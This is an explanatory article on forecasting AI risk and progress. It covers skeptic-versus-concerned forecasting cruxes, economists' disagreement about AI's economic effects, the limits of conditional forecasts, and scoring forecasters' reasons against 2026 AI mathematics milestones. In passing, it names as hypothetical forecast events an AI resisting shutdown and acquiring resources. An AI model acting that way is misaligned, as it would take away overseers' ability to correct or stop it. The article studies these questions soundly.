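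If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They are expected to converge because METR is more likely not to find the abilities, which would reassure Yael. By Yael's own 31.5% estimate, the expected difference stays at 22.7 points, since nobody with consistent beliefs can expect their own forecast to fall on average. The difference shrinks by one point only because the formula moves the probability toward Blake's lower figure. This change reflects how little of the gap comes from their different expectations about METR's findings.

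In the median pair, the question about the five alignment researchers would increase the expected disagreement by about 10%. The concerned participant would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. The skeptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The expected disagreement grew because both participants thought the researchers would probably not change their minds.

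The 2070 question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The question also had the highest value of information for the concerned group. Yet of all 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Coding "expects explosive growth" as a reason for concern would therefore have been wrong for many participants.

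These rankings are fragile because they come from only 22 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance, only a few questions kept their high positions. A better crux may also exist. For a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions whose answers might change people's views of AI risk.

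### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible causes of the disagreement. One was that the camps had not engaged with each other's arguments, as critics of the 2022 tournament suspected. The researchers found moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that human survival would require many things to go right.

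The small values of the cruxes suggest that different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Differences over the longer term were a much better-supported explanation. Both camps thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

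The organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.) Over a thousand years, the camps gave similar total probabilities of 30% and 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the danger would come. But the thousand-year totals also include harms short of extinction, which explains part of the agreement. The median probabilities of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were still 0.02% and 12%.

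The skeptics' reasons for a long delay are specific enough to code. They expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, robots to lag behind software, and useful training data to run short. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without people deploying it widely, while the concerned group gave it a 4% chance.

The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The organizers drew this conclusion mainly from what participants wrote and said, and did not test it separately.

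One reader of the summary objected that a taste for long arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned group applies it to other subjects too. Another suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. The institute's open questions include whether the difference would persist in other debates. Asking both camps to forecast an unrelated topic with the same structure would be a reasonable test.

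*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas the original report's subtitle mentioned the approach's "potential and pitfalls".

### Separating AI's pace from its effects

A larger study used conditional forecasts to separate two possible sources of disagreement about AI's effect on the economy. People may expect different progress in AI, or they may expect the same progress to have different effects. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published estimates, such as Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In this view, forecasters differ over how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less over how quickly businesses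 will adopt it or how well it can replace human services.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They gave probabilities for three scenarios, much like those in LEAP's first survey, and then forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario. These are the economists' answers:

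| AI's abilities by the end of 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate: can do almost all such jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid: surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% |

The scenarios also changed longer-term forecasts. The median economist expected 58.3% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, but 55% in the rapid scenario.

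To find the source of the disagreement, Karger and colleagues extended the law of total variance, which separates disagreement from uncertainty, by also separating variation within scenarios from variation between them. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Their invented example has two forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
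|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's growth forecast gets four times the weight in that scenario, and the pooled average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for the other scenario. The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or 5.39, which is 89% of the total variance of 6.05.

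Most of the 89% of variance associated with AI's pace comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, rather than from disagreement between them. Giving both forecasters the pooled growth figures and letting only their probabilities of rapid progress differ isolates their disagreement about pace. A would then expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. The variance of those two numbers is 0.65, or 11% of the total, which leaves 78% for uncertainty about the scenario.

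Variation within scenarios divides in the same way. The standard deviations that A and B gave account for 8% of the total, and their different growth forecasts for the same scenario account for 3%. In this example, the disagreement consists of that 3% and the 11% that concerns AI's pace, so about three-quarters of it is about pace.

The economists' real forecasts show a very different pattern:

| Part of the total variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2030 |
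|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was about fifty times as large as disagreement about its pace. The pattern held for labor force participation, unemployment, household income and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth, and in the other groups of respondents. Karger and colleagues reject Cunningham's conclusion because the economists differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy.

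A simpler comparison supports them. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. When LEAP surveyed its own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in this study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both.

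### How far the economic result reaches

The published variances imply that, on average, economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. With a one-point effect on growth, that 13-point difference in probability would change a forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself differed by much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. Because the economists expected even rapid progress to have modest effects, their disagreement about AI's pace could explain little of their disagreement about growth.

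It could matter more in a group that includes people who expect explosive growth. Cunningham compared forecasts from many sources, while Karger and colleagues acknowledge their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the AI industry. Both conclusions may be right about the people they describe.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also pushes the result toward disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed more about the probability of the slow scenario than about that of the rapid one, and the middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ran from 17% to 60%. The decomposition counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. Since the median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about two of the 16 percentage points, too little to reverse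 the finding for 2030.

The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030 but don't specify how it develops over the next twenty years. Two economists who assume rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the method would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 12% of the variance in forecasts of labor force participation for 2030 and 40% for 2050. Some of that increase may be disagreement about later progress in AI.

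Respondents may also have pictured different abilities even for 2030, because each scenario combined research, software, robotics and more. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. Respondents whose rationales departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

A language model tagged the considerations in these rationales. Economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth from advanced AI was that businesses would adopt it slowly and unevenly, as they had electricity and personal computers. This is consistent with a disagreement about economics, but if nearly every economist expects slow adoption, they may disagree about how slow it will be.

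### The limits of conditional forecasts

People often give conditional forecasts that contradict their other answers. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and a crux a 50% chance, and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 12% if the crux resolved yes. Their forecast if it resolved no would have to be −2%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the forecast after a yes and calculated the other, so a careless answer could distort a question's score even if it didn't imply an impossible probability.

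Karger and colleagues faced a similar problem when they calculated each person's forecast for the combined slow and moderate scenario. Some respondents' answers implied a negative variance. They removed these answers, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question (an appendix table gives 6% to 16%), and generally a larger share of the public's. The negative variances may come from the respondents' beliefs or from the shape of the fitted curves. Either way, the results describe only the people whose answers were consistent.

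Using AI forecasters doesn't yet solve this problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Choosing cruxes that resolve soon limits how much of the disagreement they can explain. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If the camps differ mainly over what happens after 2050, a question that resolves in 2030 will settle little of their disagreement. The organizers also asked about one crux at a time. Several together might explain far more than 5% of the gap, but their separate percentages can't be added because the events are related. For example, an AI that can acquire resources and avoid shutdown is also more likely to be able to write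 and release better AI.

A conditional forecast can also link two events without implying that one causes the other. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy would help them win. Similarly, someone might think AI regulation would help and still forecast a higher risk of catastrophe if Congress regulates AI, because frightening events would probably have come first.

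This matters most to anyone choosing a policy. Researchers explaining a disagreement want to know what an expert would believe after learning that something had happened, which is what a conditional forecast measures. But the expert also learns other things from the same news. Some concerned participants said they would be *less* worried if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because the finding would show that testing worked. Their answers combined a belief about dangerous AI with one about the quality of the tests, and researchers can't separate the two using a single number.

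People may also imagine the same event differently. If told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried expert might picture it defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless laboratory result that technically met the criteria. Each would give a conditional forecast close to their existing view. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing the event in more detail. To find out whether people change their forecasts as much as they predicted, researchers have to ask them again once it is known whether the event happened.

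## Checking the reasons against what happened

By December 2026, AI had reached several milestones that experts had disagreed about a year or more earlier, so researchers can now compare the experts' reasons with what happened. Reasons are harder to score than forecasts, which require only a number and an outcome, because most reasons combine a factual claim with an assumption about what follows from it.

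### How to score a reason

Researchers first rewrite each reason as a claim that could turn out to be false. "AI isn't creative" might become "by the end of 2027, no AI system will contribute an original step to the proof of a famous open problem". Before anyone knows the outcome, they write down what evidence would support the claim, refute it, or leave it undecided. Afterward, judges who haven't seen the forecasts compare each claim with the evidence.

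The judges also need to decide whether the claim mattered in the way the expert expected. Suppose an expert gives a low forecast for self-driving taxis because regulators will be slow to license them. That claim could be true and the forecast still too low, because companies might expand rapidly in the few cities that already allow the cars.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. An expert who expects a lawsuit to bankrupt a company will get an excellent score if the company wins the lawsuit and then goes bankrupt because of a fire. This kind of luck should even out over many questions, but a survey about AI may have only a few that resolve in its first years.

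### LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems

The clearest case so far concerns the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved one. Between August 18 and September 15 of that year, LEAP's organizers asked how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

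The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The top quarter of experts gave at least 50% for 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 30% to 81%.

Under the resolution criteria, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, the answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial help from AI have found one. To decide whether the help was substantial, the organizers will ask five mathematicians who specialize in the field. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

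Many low forecasters cited the record of one solution in 25 years, which is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between the survey and the end of 2030 would be 1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3), or about 19%. The same calculation gives 9% for 2027 and 46% for 2040. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are therefore close to what an expert would give if they expected the old rate to continue and assumed that AI would help with any solution. This may be a coincidence, because other experts reached their numbers in very different ways.

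Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper, gives one of the most detailed explanations in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was so low because the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years. The biggest influence on his later forecasts was DeepMind's January 2025 statement that it was close to solving a problem, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes.

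Mayland was surprised that the median for 2030 was only half as high, and suggested that some panelists had never seen the statement or had given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules. Mayland also did a "pre-mortem" (imagining that a forecast has failed and asking why) and concluded that underestimating AI's progress was more likely than overestimating it.

### The proofs of September to November 2026

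The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed at some point becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

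In OpenAI's example, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company's explanation that the proof establishes alternatives C and D in that statement. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without an outside force.

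On the same day, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

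### Which reasons held

Nobody set criteria in 2025 for scoring the panel's reasons, so the verdicts in this table benefit from hindsight. The reasons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of high and low forecasters.

| Reason | Mostly given by | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind is close to solving Navier–Stokes | High forecasters | OpenAI solved it | Right problem, wrong company |
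| AI's gains on math tests will continue | High | AI won olympiad gold in 2025 and helped solve two of the prize problems in 2026 | Yes |
| Computers can check proofs, which suits AI | High | Lean verified both proofs | Yes |
| Some problems suit numerical exploration | High | The Navier–Stokes proof extended a method that did not use computers | Not for Navier–Stokes |
| Better language models, with tools and human help, will be enough | High | Language models, Lean and mathematicians produced the proofs | Yes, on the public evidence |
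| The problems need new concepts that AI can't supply | Low forecasters | People supplied the main idea for Navier–Stokes; Claude supplied key steps for Riemann | Partly for Navier–Stokes, not for Riemann |
| Only one problem has fallen in 25 years | Low | Two more fell within 11 weeks | True, but a poor guide |
| The two-year rule makes 2027 and 2030 almost impossible | Low | Proofs appeared in 2026 | Probably for 2027, not for 2030 |

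Whether DeepMind's forecast was right depends on how researchers word the claim. The company's head had spoken of "a year or year and a half", which would have meant July 2026 at the latest. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a set of notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, still describes the problem as open on June 2 of that year. OpenAI's proof appeared about two months after DeepMind's deadline. The forecast failed if the claim was that DeepMind would solve the problem, but it held up well if the claim was that people close to the work had good grounds to think AI would soon solve it.

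Some experts who gave low forecasts also relied on authority. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI solved one of them 15 months later. Experts who dismissed DeepMind's statement as corporate publicity were following a sensible general rule, but in this case the statement was closer to the truth than that of the Clay president, who had no commercial interest.

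The best example of a good forecast with a faulty reason comes from high forecasters who named Navier–Stokes as a problem suited to numerical exploration. Quanta Magazine explains that computer simulations had dominated work on blowup since 2013. But the AI agents built on a different approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who combined infinitely many smooth solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed no computer. However, combining the solutions could make the outside force irregular, which the official problem does not allow. The agents completed the remaining step by finding a way to keep the force smooth.

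The same history partly supports the low forecasters. They said a solution would need a deep conceptual breakthrough, and people had supplied much of it before AI was involved. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the description of applying known techniques fairly well, but top mathematicians would not have found it very easy.

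The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the low forecasters' view. As late as March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge did not yet fully understand. So Tao may have been right about what the proof required, and the low forecasters wrong to assume that AI could not provide it.

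In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of a third problem, Yang–Mills, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. This proof also built on an earlier mathematician's work, extending techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. This suggests that some famous problems may have stayed open because few people were willing to spend years on a known but very complicated approach, and that AI could solve them through sheer effort. The institute's summary of the panel's rationales does not include this reason.

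The dispute about architecture shows why researchers should define terms in advance. Several low forecasters thought AI would need a new design, such as a "neurosymbolic" system, which combines a neural network with formal logic. High forecasters expected improved language models to succeed with tools such as Lean. A language model that writes Lean and has a computer check the logic could fit either description. High forecasters have the better case because they named Lean, but a defender of the low forecasters could argue that this is the neurosymbolic system they said AI would need.

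### Whether the question has resolved

The question has not formally resolved for any of its three dates. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, a reference page that tracks the Clay Institute's listings, reports that on November 23, 2026 the institute still labeled both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis "Active" instead of solved. On September 11, the institute had called Navier–Stokes "apparently" settled and announced that it would follow its usual prize rules. Asked about the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, its president, Martin Bridson, replied, "We haven't decided," according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

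Those rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, win general acceptance among mathematicians, and have been in print for at least two years. Even if the two years for Navier–Stokes began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, they would end in September 2028, too late for the 2027 question. A proof that appears in a qualifying publication by the end of 2028 could still meet the rules in time for the 2030 question, but the institute may take longer. It announced the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, about seven years after the proof.

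LEAP's criteria require only a credible report by the institute that someone has found a solution, not the award of a prize, though Mayland and many low forecasters assumed that the full prize rules would apply. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the money, but that should make no difference. If the institute plainly states before the end of 2027 that either problem has been solved, LEAP's organizers could reasonably answer yes for 2027.

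The choice greatly affects the scores. LEAP scores probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 2027: 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2027: 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Median expert, 2030: 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
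| Mayland, 2030: 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the organizers apply the two-year rule, an expert who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics will get an excellent score for 2027, and so will Mayland, whose reason was correct. The scores alone don't show which of them had the correct reason.

The five mathematicians must also agree that AI's help was substantial. The proofs seem likely to satisfy even the stricter reading that low forecasters preferred. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, which the criteria allow.

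The Riemann hypothesis could cause a dispute, because the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate draft proof of about 900 pages without AI. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. If it is right, someone on the panel of five might doubt that the solution needed AI. But under the criteria, what matters is whether people could have produced the AI-assisted part of the solution, and Masullo's argument is a different one.

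### FrontierMath

In LEAP's first survey, panelists forecast the highest score any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by three dates, the last of them January 1, 2031. The best score when the organizers wrote the question was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by the last date and the median member of the public expected 50%. Among the experts, 23% gave a median forecast of at least 90%.

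The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted only 32% by the end of that year. LEAP's question is about the highest score reached by its deadline, so later models can only raise the result, unless the organizers adjust it because test problems leaked into a model's training data. The median expert's forecast was therefore about 19 points too low, with more than four years left before the deadline.

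Low forecasters on the panel were wrong to doubt that AI companies would invest in mathematics. A researcher at OpenAI estimated the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof alone at several million dollars. Low forecasters also thought good mathematical training data was scarce. The score doesn't show whether they were right, because companies may have found enough data, generated it, or managed with less.

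Of the forecasters who had argued from an S-shaped curve, those who thought the steepest part was still to come were right. But a score can't exceed 100%, so progress on this test must now flatten. Anyone who predicted eventual flattening without giving a date will be right too, so a reason can be scored only if it includes a date.

### How the 2022 forecasters did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an earlier check. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the 2022 forecasts. Four outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU), and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

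| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. This may be partly because experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts were again further off.

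Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. A general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field could explain both results without any special insight into AI.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the prediction of no change.

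The institute had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose views on the distant future to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. One would expect this if the two camps disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggested.

### Why one surprise can't rank experts

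The mathematics results favor the high forecasters, but they don't by themselves show that those forecasters understood AI better. If one expert gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the event happens, the first expert's view becomes four times as credible relative to the second's as it was before. A forecaster who gave 95% to every AI milestone would also have gained from these results, even more than the high forecasters did, without understanding AI.

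More questions help only if they provide separate evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probabilities for the four AI outcomes were about 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view. But all four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved after 2022. Someone who underestimated that would have been wrong about all four, so the combined evidence is probably not much stronger than a single ratio.

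A standard formula gives a sense of how much information correlated questions provide. If a forecaster's errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, four questions provide as much information as 1.2 independent questions, and a hundred provide only as much as 1.25. LEAP's questions about FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems both depend on AI's mathematical ability, so they are probably closer to this case than to independence.

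Errors are also correlated *between* experts. When nearly everyone's forecast is too low, ranking the panel by accuracy mostly orders them from the highest forecast to the lowest. To separate understanding from optimism, researchers need questions on which AI fell short of expectations as well as ones on which it exceeded them. Questions about adoption might reveal some shortfalls, because a company can have a very capable model long before hospitals or taxi passengers use it. Accurate forecasts that were high for mathematics and low for adoption would be evidence of understanding, because a consistent optimist would have been too high on adoption.

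Forecasters don't always consider how questions are connected. In a comment that Zvi quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes ten weeks earlier. Some forecasters may have thought Navier–Stokes was unusually easy for AI, which was reasonable at the time given how much of the method already existed.

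### Whether forecasts and reasons moved together

LEAP asked about AI's impact by 2040 in two surveys, which gives another way to check reasons. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 on the scale from 5 to 10, about twice as far as experts, and the public hardly moved. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, grew from 38% to 53%.

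The Forecasting Research Institute reported how the forecasts changed, but not whether the people who changed them also gave different reasons. The large changes went in both directions, whereas most would probably have gone the same way if the news had clearly refuted one side's reasons.

The panel's forecasts of a more immediate measure changed even less smoothly. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

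The median expert also expected the figure to reach 8 hours in 2030. Together, the medians imply that the record would grow 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026 and then take about three or four years to grow by a similar factor. Many panelists must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown. Their rationales should include a reason for it, which coders could record now and check against METR's results each year.

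Researchers could also test directly whether forecasts change when the reasons given for them weaken. Coders could divide the cognitive limitations that panelists named in the first survey into those that had clearly eased by spring 2026 and those that had not. If the reasons supported the forecasts, experts who had named a limitation that eased should have raised their forecasts more than the others. If both groups changed their forecasts equally, the limitation was probably not what had kept the forecast low. Some panelists had named mathematics as something AI could not do, and all the proofs appeared after the eighth survey, so the next repeat of the question will be a stronger test.

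### Whether good reasoning predicts good forecasts

The link that Karvetski and colleagues found between ways of reasoning and accuracy was modest. One analysis covered 485 people and 27,507 rationales from a 2019 tournament. The other covered 69,263 forecasts made between 2010 and 2015. These are the correlations between features of people's rationales and their accuracy:

| Feature | 2019 | 2010–2015 |
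|---|---|---|
| Comparing the event with similar past events | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing competing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Squaring the highest figure gives about 0.10, so even the best feature accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of that may come from the mix of people, since the earlier tournaments included trained forecasters, teams and superforecasters, who were more accurate and also wrote longer rationales. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because comparisons with past events and attention to competing views both predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did.

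The study also supports reading rationales instead of asking people how they reason. In the last year of the earlier tournaments, forecasters ticked a box if they had compared the event with similar ones. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the software's reading of the same people's rationales correlated with it at 0.33. The two measures agreed only weakly.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* later applied the approach to more patterns of reasoning, but its rationales also come from general forecasting tournaments. Only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament were about technology, and 279 were about politics and international relations. Elections and missile tests have many precedents, and the past is usually a good guide to them.

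On the Millennium Prize question, the same habit of comparing with the past led forecasters in the wrong direction. The low forecasters relied on how often mathematicians had solved such problems, so software that rewards comparisons with the past would probably have given their rationales higher scores. In 2022, superforecasters, who make such comparisons more than most people, also gave the lower probabilities for AI.

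The accuracy of a forecast based on past cases depends on which cases the forecaster includes. A forecaster who used the same method but compared the prize problems with other tasks that AI had recently mastered would have made a higher forecast. LEAP's organizers already score both forecasts and rationales, so as more questions resolve, they could test which comparisons predict more accurate forecasts about AI.
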